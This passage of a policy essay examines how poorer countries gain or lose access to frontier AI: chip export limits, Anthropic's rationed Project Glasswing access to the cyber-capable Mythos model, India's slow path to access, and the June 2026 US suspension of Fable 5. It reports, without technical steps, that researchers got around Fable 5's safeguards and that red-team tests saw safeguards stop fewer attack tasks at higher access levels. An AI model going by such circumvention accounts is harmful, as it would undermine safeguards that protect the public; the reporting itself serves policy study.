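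The 12-million-TPP limit is low enough to constrain training. At the same 40% efficiency, 750 H100s running for a year would perform about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Framework's threshold for controlling weights. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so almost any attacker who already has a dangerous model would stay below the limit.

Location checks would use signals from the chips themselves to show whether they are still where the buyer said they would be. This would help against smuggling, which is a current concern. Johnson cites reports that a company called Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Location checks would not reveal renting, though, because someone in Shanghai can use a chip that never leaves Malaysia. Commerce's announcement of the Qatar deal does not mention location checks.

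None of these conditions requires the importing country to test models or set up an incident response team, but they may still lead Malaysia to improve its oversight. The Vanguard USA reports that, shortly before the November rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use. Officials could use those records to find the sites capable of large training runs, then ask the operators about safety as well as about Chinese customers.

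## Rationed access to cyber-capable models: India and Project Glasswing

Chip rules limit who can own large amounts of computing power. In 2026 American companies and officials also began deciding, one organisation at a time, who could use certain finished models. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged too good at breaking into software for public release. In April Anthropic offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. India opened talks with the company the same month, but its national cyber agency, CERT-In, did not start its first small tests until November.

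### Why Anthropic withheld the model

All large software contains mistakes, and some of them let an intruder steal data or take over a machine. Many survive for years because few people are skilled enough to find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser.

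One flaw was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. Anthropic says its model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. This is the company's own account, but the developers had already patched all three systems, so the flaws were evidently real.

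A public release would have given attackers the same skill before defenders had repaired many flaws. Safeguards could not yet reliably prevent this, because a defender checking whether a flaw is dangerous makes much the same request as an attacker planning to use it. Anthropic admitted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. It also expected many other companies to have models this capable within 6 to 12 months, possibly without protection against misuse. Glasswing was therefore an attempt to repair flaws before then, much as Toner recommends with her "adaptation buffers".

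Eleven outside organisations, all American, joined at the launch, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, and to run penetration tests (simulated attacks that show how an intruder might get in). Anthropic covered up to $100 million of this use. After that, it planned to charge $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for a later version, about two-thirds lower.

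### Who got in

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before it could use the model. Many of them supply power, water, health care or communications, and many others maintain software that organisations around the world rely on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

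The company did not name the countries, but according to Business Today (2026), the Financial Times named 14 of them: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and India. India is the only low- or middle-income country on the list. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* notes that the list came from one person familiar with the matter. Since the total is "more than 15", at least two countries are missing from the list. Another poorer country may therefore have received access, but no report names one.

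The 100-million figure partly explains the list. Anthropic chose organisations mainly by how many people depend on their software, and very few organisations in small countries would rank highly. Malawi has fewer than 25 million people, so even a complete failure of its tax, banking and electricity systems would affect far fewer than 100 million. Choosing this way is reasonable if the aim is to repair widely shared software quickly, and Malawi benefits from repairs to Linux if Malawian engineers install the update. But nobody in Glasswing has much reason to examine software that only Malawi uses.

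### India's search for access

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called a meeting with the IT minister in April to assess the threat Mythos could pose to the country's banks. She told the banks to bring in the best security specialists they could and asked the Indian Banks' Association to set up a joint system for responding to attacks. The Indian Express reported that officials were also worried by news that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos. The foreign ministry had already opened talks with Anthropic about protecting banks, power and telecoms.

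In May the talks shifted towards the American government. Anthropic had told Indian officials that Washington would decide whether and when any country or company got the model, according to unnamed officials cited in *Mythos threat* by Roy, Bhatia and Sen. India wanted to run Mythos in a secure setup, preferably inside the country, and had already picked a facility and shortlisted experts. The American ambassador said his government was reviewing some of the requests of a "trusted partner". Meanwhile the software companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were patching their products with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model they could already buy.

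Reports conflict on whether Indian agencies had access to Claude Mythos in June. On 5 June, Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost* reported that they had received it through Glasswing. Two days later, The Indian Express (2026) named four that were "understood to have received access": CERT-In, the police's cybercrime centre, the centre that protects critical infrastructure, and a telecoms fraud platform. On 3 July, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, said that India was still talking to the United States "to get access" (Prokerala, *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model*, 2026). On 13 July, he said the formal process was still under negotiation and called American export restrictions a hurdle.

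The most likely explanation is that Anthropic selected the agencies in early June, but that they had no working access before the American government suspended the model later that month. New members first had to meet the security requirements, which takes time. When the government let Anthropic restore Mythos, American organisations got it back first and foreign partners were still waiting on 2 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Indian Express itself later wrote that CERT-In had only been "in contention" in June. An agency may have used the model for a few days before losing it, but Krishnan spoke of getting access and never mentioned getting it back.

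Krishnan's claim about substitutes also comes in two versions. On 3 July he said that existing models could handle around 60–70% of the testing exercise. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reported that the substitutes had an estimated 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. The difference matters because a weaker model might complete 65% of the planned tests, such as checking code for familiar kinds of mistake, and still miss nearly every flaw that only Mythos could find, which were the flaws India wanted it for. Neither report explains how officials arrived at the number, so it is best treated as a rough planning estimate. CERT-In still had useful work to do while it waited. It set up a "war room" where it used other models to find and fix flaws, partly as a rehearsal for Mythos.

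IT ministry sources confirmed in early November that CERT-In had access to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). They expected a slow process and said that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". An official told The Indian Express, in *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, that the agency does not want to send large amounts of sensitive government data to Mythos because the model runs on servers outside the agency's control. CERT-In is testing the model with small sets of data and has not let it scan important systems extensively.

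The worry is understandable because, to find flaws in India's national identity system, the model has to read the system's code and then list ways to break in. By default, Anthropic keeps what customers send to Mythos for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. The Indian Express relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic engineers were helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. Indian officials have not publicly linked this to their caution, but any foreign government would notice it. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers store the data on cloud infrastructure they control, with automated monitoring for misuse. That would address part of India's concern, though the model would still run elsewhere.

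India is one of the importing countries best placed to get access. It has a large market, software companies that serve banks worldwide, and a government that Washington wants to keep away from Chinese suppliers. Even so, India took about seven months to get from first talks to small experiments, longer than the low end of Anthropic's forecast for when rivals would catch up.

### What approved users can do

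In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider programme with three levels of access, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The higher levels have fewer automatic blocks.

| Level | Work allowed | Who can apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, some individual researchers | Anthropic, usually within days |
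| Red Team Access | Simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test | Company and government test teams, security testing firms | Anthropic, possibly after a few weeks |
| Specialized Access | The same for power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers and government networks | A small group of authorised organisations; existing Glasswing members move here | Anthropic together with the American government |

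Anthropic tested the effect of these access levels using Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale. It gave the model ten tasks, each requiring a multi-stage cyberattack, and ran each task five times. For a user with no special approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, which is meant to block attacks like these, they stopped 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

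With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 also did better on this benchmark than Mythos 5.1, one of the restricted models, by 67.6% to 61.7%. Anyone could therefore buy a model with roughly the same attack skills as a restricted one, and only the safeguards prevented them from using those skills. Anthropic had largely moved from rationing the models themselves to rationing permission to use such skills. This makes it easier to give a new defender access, but a general method for getting around the safeguards would help every customer who wanted to attack.

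The lowest level is an improvement for importing countries. A bank in Nairobi can apply for it, and only the top level requires review by the American government. But the top level covers the systems whose failure would do the most harm. A central bank needs a foreign government's agreement to use Mythos to simulate an attack on its own interbank payment system.

OpenAI follows a similar policy. In September it announced that it would sell GPT-6 Astra widely but give full cyber functions only to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI says its programme for approved defenders, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red, and accepts applications from individuals as well as organisations. Anthropic at first withheld a whole model, while OpenAI withheld only some functions, but the two approaches have converged. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are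 the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power in the industry, because two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. If one company turns a country down for commercial reasons, the country can apply to the other. Applying to the other company helps much less if the American government objects, since it also asked OpenAI to limit an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

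### Where defences are weakest

The World Bank's *Major trends shaping finance in emerging markets today* reports that 77% of "high-risk" emerging and developing economies have weak cyber defences. "High-risk" here describes the financial sector, where trouble could come from bad loans or government debt, and not how often hackers attack. Most high-risk economies are lower-income countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. The Financial Times list of Glasswing countries includes none from these regions.

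*World Bank reports high cyber risks in emerging economies* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, compares the 77% with the 12% of high-income countries that have relatively weak capacity. This exaggerates the gap between rich and poor countries, because it compares only the financially riskiest of the poorer countries with all the rich ones. The overlap of fragile banks and weak defences is still worrying, because an attack that a strong bank could absorb may start a run on a weak one.

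AI also makes attacks cheap. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimates that launching one costs between $50 and $10,000 depending on the model, according to ABA Banking Journal's *BIS* (2026). *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the BIS, adds that attackers need less expertise and time than before. The BIS expects attackers to gain more than defenders even if both adopt AI at the same pace, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to protect every system.

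Cheap attempts help attackers because they can afford many of them, as a calculation with invented odds shows. Suppose each $50 attempt on a bank has a 1% chance of success. An attacker with $10,000 can make 200 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. If the bank repairs enough flaws to halve the odds of each attempt, the chance falls only to 63%. To get it below 10%, the bank would have to cut the odds of each attempt to about one in 1,900, roughly a 19th of the original. Real attempts are not independent, since repeating a failed attack against the same defence adds little, so the attacker's true advantage is smaller. Still, a bank that repairs only some of its flaws may get much less protection than it expects.

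### Rationing or breadth

The argument for rationing is that every new member could leak the capability or misuse it. In April, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to the model when only a few dozen organisations had it. Anthropic also cannot learn from vetting what a member will do with the flaws it finds. For example, India's centre for critical infrastructure operates under a technical intelligence agency, and any intelligence agency has a reason to keep a useful flaw secret instead of reporting it. This concern is not limited to new members, since the American government has reportedly used Mythos for offence.

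Glasswing members have only hosted access to the model, which limits some of this risk. An intruder who steals a member's login can use the model only until someone notices and closes the account. Anthropic cannot recall a stolen list of unrepaired flaws that the model found, but such a list would usually cover only one organisation's systems.

One argument for wider access is that banks in different countries use the same software. Infosys sells its banking software, Finacle, to financial firms around the world. If attackers find a flaw in it, they could exploit banks in many countries at once, including countries whose own banks have Mythos. A breach at one bank can also affect banks abroad through payment links. In 2016 hackers who had broken into the computer systems of Bangladesh's central bank sent false payment orders to New York and stole $81 million. Chatham House argues that shutting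 out foreign defenders does nothing to prepare the United States for a global financial crash that AI helps to cause, and weakens the cooperation needed to handle one.

Anthropic seems to accept much of this. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its forecast that other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months also supports widening access quickly. In the leak-and-repair example, wider access was the safer policy if attackers would get an equally capable open model within about eleven months. But the forecast covered other companies' models in general, and an open one may take longer.

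Access to the models does not by itself fix vulnerabilities, however. Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. Anthropic says the true number could be five times as high, because the members' figure comes from a survey of a few of them. By October, developers had released just over 9,300 patches, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*. If each patch fixes one flaw, they had dealt with about 7% of the total, and customers still had to install the updates. Glasswing's members include some of the best-staffed technology companies in the world. A ministry with two security engineers could easily end up with a long list of weaknesses that it cannot fix and must keep secret.

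Giving defenders the results without the model avoids part of this problem. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) introduced a service in which Mythos scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos to write an attack, and a person must approve every repair. This suits poorer countries fairly well, because it needs less expertise and gives an intruder less to steal. But the customer needs the source code, which a government that buys foreign software often does not have, and must send that code to an American company. CERT-In's worry about outside servers would apply here too.

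### When a cyber failure would be catastrophic

Most cyber failures are costly but not catastrophic. When one bank goes down, its customers lose money and time, but other banks keep working and engineers can restore the records from a backup. The Bangladesh theft crossed borders but harmed few people outside the country.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for attacks that could affect more than 100 million people, a threshold that measures reach and only loosely reflects severity. If India's payment apps stop for an afternoon, several hundred million people may be affected, but most will be fine by evening. To cause severe harm on that scale, a failure would have to last as well as spread. For example, attackers might use a flaw in widely used banking software to alter account balances in dozens of countries, a little at a time, for months. The backups would then contain the false balances too.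 Banks could no longer prove who owned what, and businesses might be unable to pay wages or import food for weeks.

Healthy banks offer only partial protection against this. The World Bank found that the typical bank in emerging and developing economies had capital worth 18.2% of its risk-weighted assets in 2024, and that 78% of banks could survive a steep rise in bad loans. That capital can cover losses from theft or unpaid debts, but it cannot restart a payment system or reconstruct lost records.

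A blackout could also become catastrophic by starting a war. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, and if a large part of India's grid failed during a military crisis between them, Indian leaders would have to decide quickly whether Pakistan had caused it. A criminal group could cause such a failure without intending to start a war. Investigators with good tools might identify the culprit sooner, which is one reason to give national response teams access to cyber-capable models even if those teams protect no software that other countries use.

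The choice of members therefore depends on which danger matters more. Helping many poorer countries repair their own systems would prevent many damaging failures and mostly benefit their own people. Repairing the few products that banks everywhere share is more urgent for preventing a worldwide financial failure. For that purpose, the most useful Indian member may be Infosys rather than CERT-In. In June, officials were still discussing access for India's largest software companies.

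## A sudden suspension of access: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreigners from using them. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. India was still trying to get Mythos working at the time. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

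### The order and how it ended

Fable 5 was sold to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was available only to members of Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic withdrew both new models within hours, but customers could still use all its other models, including Opus 4.8, the strongest of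 them.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the problem was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the problem could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that officials had evaluated the risks themselves (S&P Global, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about the tests comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the result.

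The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, Sobhan reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the American government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

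In its own, more specific list of commitments, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings when someone finds a serious way around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter to block the reported problem, but the filter blocked harmless programming requests more often too. These commitments give the American government, the only government that was a party to them, more warning of dangerous models.

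### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Kessler said the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, do not have to approve such a letter.

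The department had often sent these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review calls the June order the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds. The Biden administration's controls on model weights had never taken effect, though an earlier order could have gone unreported because the letters are normally secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented, since earlier letters concerned specific customers and this one covered nearly everyone outside the United States.

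That breadth fits poorly with the rule Lutnick cited, which concerns military intelligence users from a few countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether hosted access is an export, since only the model's answers leave the provider's servers. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it.

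The government could reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because people can use a model's answers to train a rival model. It could also argue that some answers might themselves be controlled technical information, for instance if they help build tools for cyberattacks. The Harvard essay finds the first argument weak, because the rules on releasing software to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them. One company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it.

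A weak legal basis for a suspension gives an importing country little protection. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and a court could easily take longer to rule than the suspension lasted. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

### What users in poorer countries lost

Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* notes that few institutions depended on such new models. The best-documented disruption is small. In TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*, Dewald van Staden, a founder of the South African start-up Siglia, says he spent that Friday setting up software bots on Fable 5, and that all 275 of his bots had stopped by Sunday morning. Anthropic's older models were still running, so the bots apparently could not switch to one automatically. This is one founder's account in an opinion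 column, but it is plausible.

In India, Tata Consultancy Services had just announced a deal to give Claude to 50,000 employees. Mint's *Do Anthropic’s US strictures put India on the back foot?* reports that they could still use the earlier models. Cybersecurity companies complained more. Das and Aryan's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (2026) quotes Neehar Pathare, who runs one, as saying that repairs that had come down to hours would again take weeks. That seems exaggerated, because he also said that banks were still designing their testing systems around the new models. Pankit Desai of Sequretek, another security firm, thought losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but losing Mythos 5 was a setback.

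Desai's distinction probably holds for other countries too. An older model can usually draft a report or answer a farmer's question nearly as well as the best one. In cyber defence, a flaw that only the best model can find stays unfixed until the defender regains access, and an attacker with equally capable tools may find it first.

TechnoMag's *US Government Orders Anthropic to Cut Off Top AI Models* reported that Zimbabwean businesses and researchers had lost access to the new models but kept the older ones. None of these accounts describes a hospital, payment system or public service breaking down. The suspension would have done far more damage if it had covered every Anthropic model or come a year after the launch.

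### Where the traffic went

The most detailed evidence of switching comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of models and switch between them easily. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, added up OpenRouter's weekly traffic in tokens and concludes that Anthropic lost share mainly to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The combined columns below are sums of the figures the post gives for each company.

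| Week in June | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | GLM-5.2 | Five Chinese companies, including Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 33.0% | 0% | 66.8% |
| 9–15 (launch and order) | 20.7% | 32.3% | 0% | 67.6% |
| 16–22 | 17.7% | 29.7% | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 29.4% | 6.7% | 65.8% |

Anthropic's share fell by about three percentage points after the order, and its traffic fell by about 5% while the whole market grew. But the five Chinese companies' combined share also fell slightly, so most of GLM-5.2's users seem to have come from other Chinese models. Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other companies missing from the figures may have gained. Even if all the unlisted traffic was Chinese, the total Chinese share would have risen by only about three points.

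Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also came out within days of the order. At about a tenth of Fable 5's price, it would have attracted developers even without the order. Z.ai took advantage of the timing, saying that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment" (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in a day.

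The larger shift to Chinese models had started months earlier. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half by the summer. Fortune (2026) put the Chinese share above 60% in August and attributed the rise to price and performance. Forkast gives a lower figure, 46.4%, and links the trend to the June suspension. The price gap is large enough to explain most of the shift. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.

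### What importing countries proposed

Many of the plans that commentators now connect with the suspension predate it, though the suspension strengthened the case for them. Draft AI policies in Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya had already described dependence on American technology companies as a threat, according to iAfrica's *Africa's Four Biggest Tech Economies Admit Heavy Dependence on US Big Tech*. South Africa's draft had as well, but the government withdrew it in April because the AI tools used to write it had invented citations. India's government had chosen 12 companies to build national models under its IndiaAI Mission, launched four models and begun seeking a bigger budget for the next phase.

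Some Indians wanted to go much further and proposed a fund of $5 billion a year, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. That is less than 1% of what the largest American cloud companies expect to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* cites experts who thought that closing the gap in computing power would take tens of billions of dollars over several years. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, recommended smaller domestic and open-source models. Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models* recounts that Nandan Nilekani of Infosys and N. Chandrasekaran of Tata Consultancy Services had argued for concentrating on applications. Applications may well earn India more money, but they would leave it just as exposed to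 another order.

In Brazil, Correio Braziliense's *IA como arma de Estado* (2026) called for local or regional alternatives. It wrongly said that Americans had kept their access, which would have made the suspension look more discriminatory than it was. Teixeira's *O interruptor da Inteligência Artificial* (2026) pointed out that traditional American allies such as France and Canada had objected too.

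| Response | What it protects against | What it costs or leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a second hosted model ready | One company withdrawing one model | A second contract and regular testing; an order to all American companies would defeat two American models |
| Run an open-weight model on local machines | Any recall by a developer or its government | Chips, electricity and engineers; usually weaker than the frontier |
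| Require foreign companies to host models locally | Slow connections | Fewer services may enter the market; an American order could still bind the company |
| Build national models | A foreign government controlling the model | Tens of billions of dollars to match the frontier, much less for a modest model; chips are still imported |
| Build shared capacity in Africa | The same, for countries too small to act alone | Five to ten years of work |
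| Negotiate as a bloc | Being left out of talks about restoring access | Slow agreement among governments, and no guaranteed result |

A second supplier is the cheapest protection, and lawyers at National Law Review advised companies to find out which of their systems called Fable 5 and prepare to reroute them. A bank may also have to check a replacement against its regulator's rules before switching. Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI, which would protect it from a dispute between Washington and Anthropic but not from an order that also covered OpenAI.

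*Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) proposes that poorer countries use foreign frontier models where they help, but run public services on small open models that nobody can switch off. If access to the foreign models were suspended, a clinic could lose some quality but keep working. This approach costs far less than building a national frontier model and adds much less to global catastrophic risk.

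The Atlantic Council considers joint negotiation the most urgent response because African countries could begin it immediately. But the African Union would have little to withhold in a negotiation. Its members had almost no influence in June, and according to the report, their officials learned of the order from the news.

### A recall that works only on hosted models

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every country in an evening and then restored it with a repaired safeguard, whereas Canada could not take back the CIRUS reactor after India's nuclear test. If a developer discovered that a model could help people design a pathogen, or that it was acting against its instructions, a recall like this would stop nearly all further use while engineers worked on the problem. It would not recover stolen weights or erase what users had already saved, but no other arrangement gives anyone comparable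 power to correct a mistaken release.

The June suspension was a poor demonstration of that power because the danger was in dispute and the order excluded people by nationality. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5, but not a hospital in Nairobi. If the danger was real, the world was safer because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and had to cut off more of them than Lutnick demanded.

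Recalling a model also loses much of its value once an equally capable open model exists. Anthropic reported that Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes its weights, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found. Commerce could not withdraw copies of that model. By Anthropic's account, the suspension added almost no safety because attackers already had substitutes.

The suspension still harmed importing countries, and they may respond by choosing models that nobody can withdraw. The Atlantic Council compares it with American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s, which left foreign customers with weakened products. Those limits failed partly because people could get open-source alternatives. If users of hosted AI also switch to open models, a later suspension over a much graver danger would reach fewer users.

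How far this happens depends partly on whether foreign governments believe that a recall is about safety. In June they had two reasons to doubt that. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein also notes that the US government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

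Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions, and Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe models under clear legal rules. The government can't give much notice of an emergency recall, because attackers would use the time. But it could publish in advance what kind of evidence justifies a recall, how a company gets it lifted, and when foreign hospitals and cyber defenders regain access. It could also promise to leave older models running, as it did in June. A health ministry in Ghana would still depend on Washington but could plan for an interruption.

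### Evidence of a lasting shift

OpenRouter's figures do not show which countries the traffic came from, and its customers are developers who switch easily, so the figures are weak evidence about ministries and banks. A better test would compare foreign and American customers over the same months. Both groups lost Fable 5 and could buy cheap Chinese models, but the order was aimed at foreigners. If fear of the US government caused the switching, foreigners should have left American models faster than Americans did. Fortune reports that by mid-July Chinese models handled 58% of the tokens that American firms processed on OpenRouter, close to the share for all customers in August. This suggests that price mattered more than fear, though the two figures come from different months.

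Government spending is better evidence of a response to the suspension than speeches are. A larger IndiaAI budget would count as a response only to the extent that it exceeded what officials were already seeking before June. In August, Mint's *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start* still cited the suspension as a reason for self-reliance, so it was at least still part of the debate.

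Governments have also kept asking for hosted access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, approached Anthropic and announced in September that Claude had become available there (Mbaya, *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party*, 2026). Kenya signed a declaration on responsible AI with the company the same month (Whitehead, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, 2026).

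These governments may still be preparing for another suspension, since a country can use Claude while keeping an open model in reserve. Such preparation would show up in purchasing rules sooner than in traffic data. If health ministries and central banks start requiring a tested fallback on computers they control, and pay engineers to maintain it, the suspension will have changed how they buy AI, even if most of their traffic still goes to American companies.

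## Open-weight models from China as an alternative supply

The June suspension made importing countries more interested in models that nobody can withdraw, and the strongest of these come from China. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly keep their best models on servers they control, while Chinese developers publish their weights. Anyone can download these weights, including criminals. A country that does so no longer depends on the developer to keep the model running, but it still needs chips, electricity and engineers, and eventually a newer model.

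### What a country gets with the weights

Imran Khalid, a columnist in Karachi, argues in Mail & Guardian's *The Global South's new AI architects* (2026) that a Brazilian university or a South African bank can run a downloaded model on its own servers even if another country changes its export laws. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that users don't have to send data back to the developer. Running a model locally would meet CERT-In's objection to sending government code to Mythos.

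Open models are also cheap. AISI compared the costs of pairs of closed and open models on cyber tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. A country running an open model itself would instead pay for hardware and electricity.

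Users who have the weights can adapt them freely. In October 2025 Uganda launched Sunflower, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen that gives farmers advice in Luganda. Malaysia's NurAI adapts Chinese models to Islamic norms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A ministry that teaches a model a new language should therefore retest its safeguards, but few ministries have staff who can do so.

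The largest models need several servers. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Park 2026, *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*). At one byte each, these take up 2,800 gigabytes, so loading the model requires 20 Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Three standard eight-chip servers would cost about $720,000 and draw 34 kilowatts, at the price and power use assumed earlier for Kenya's H100s. A central bank could afford that, unlike a district hospital. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would fit on a single server costing about $240,000.

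Most of the suitable chips are American, so under the November export rule a Brazilian company might need the US government's permission to run a Chinese model in Brazil. Smaller models avoid this problem. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. A clinic with reliable electricity and one good computer could then run a model about as capable as the previous year's best.

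Organisations that host GLM-5.2 must also secure it themselves by controlling access, keeping logs, watching for abuse and testing for weaknesses, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. A provider of hosted access does much of this work for its customers.

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot used a custom licence for Kimi K3, according to TechInformed. Either company could keep its next model closed. A country's existing copies would still work, but they would become steadily less useful for defending against attackers with newer tools.

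### Who uses them

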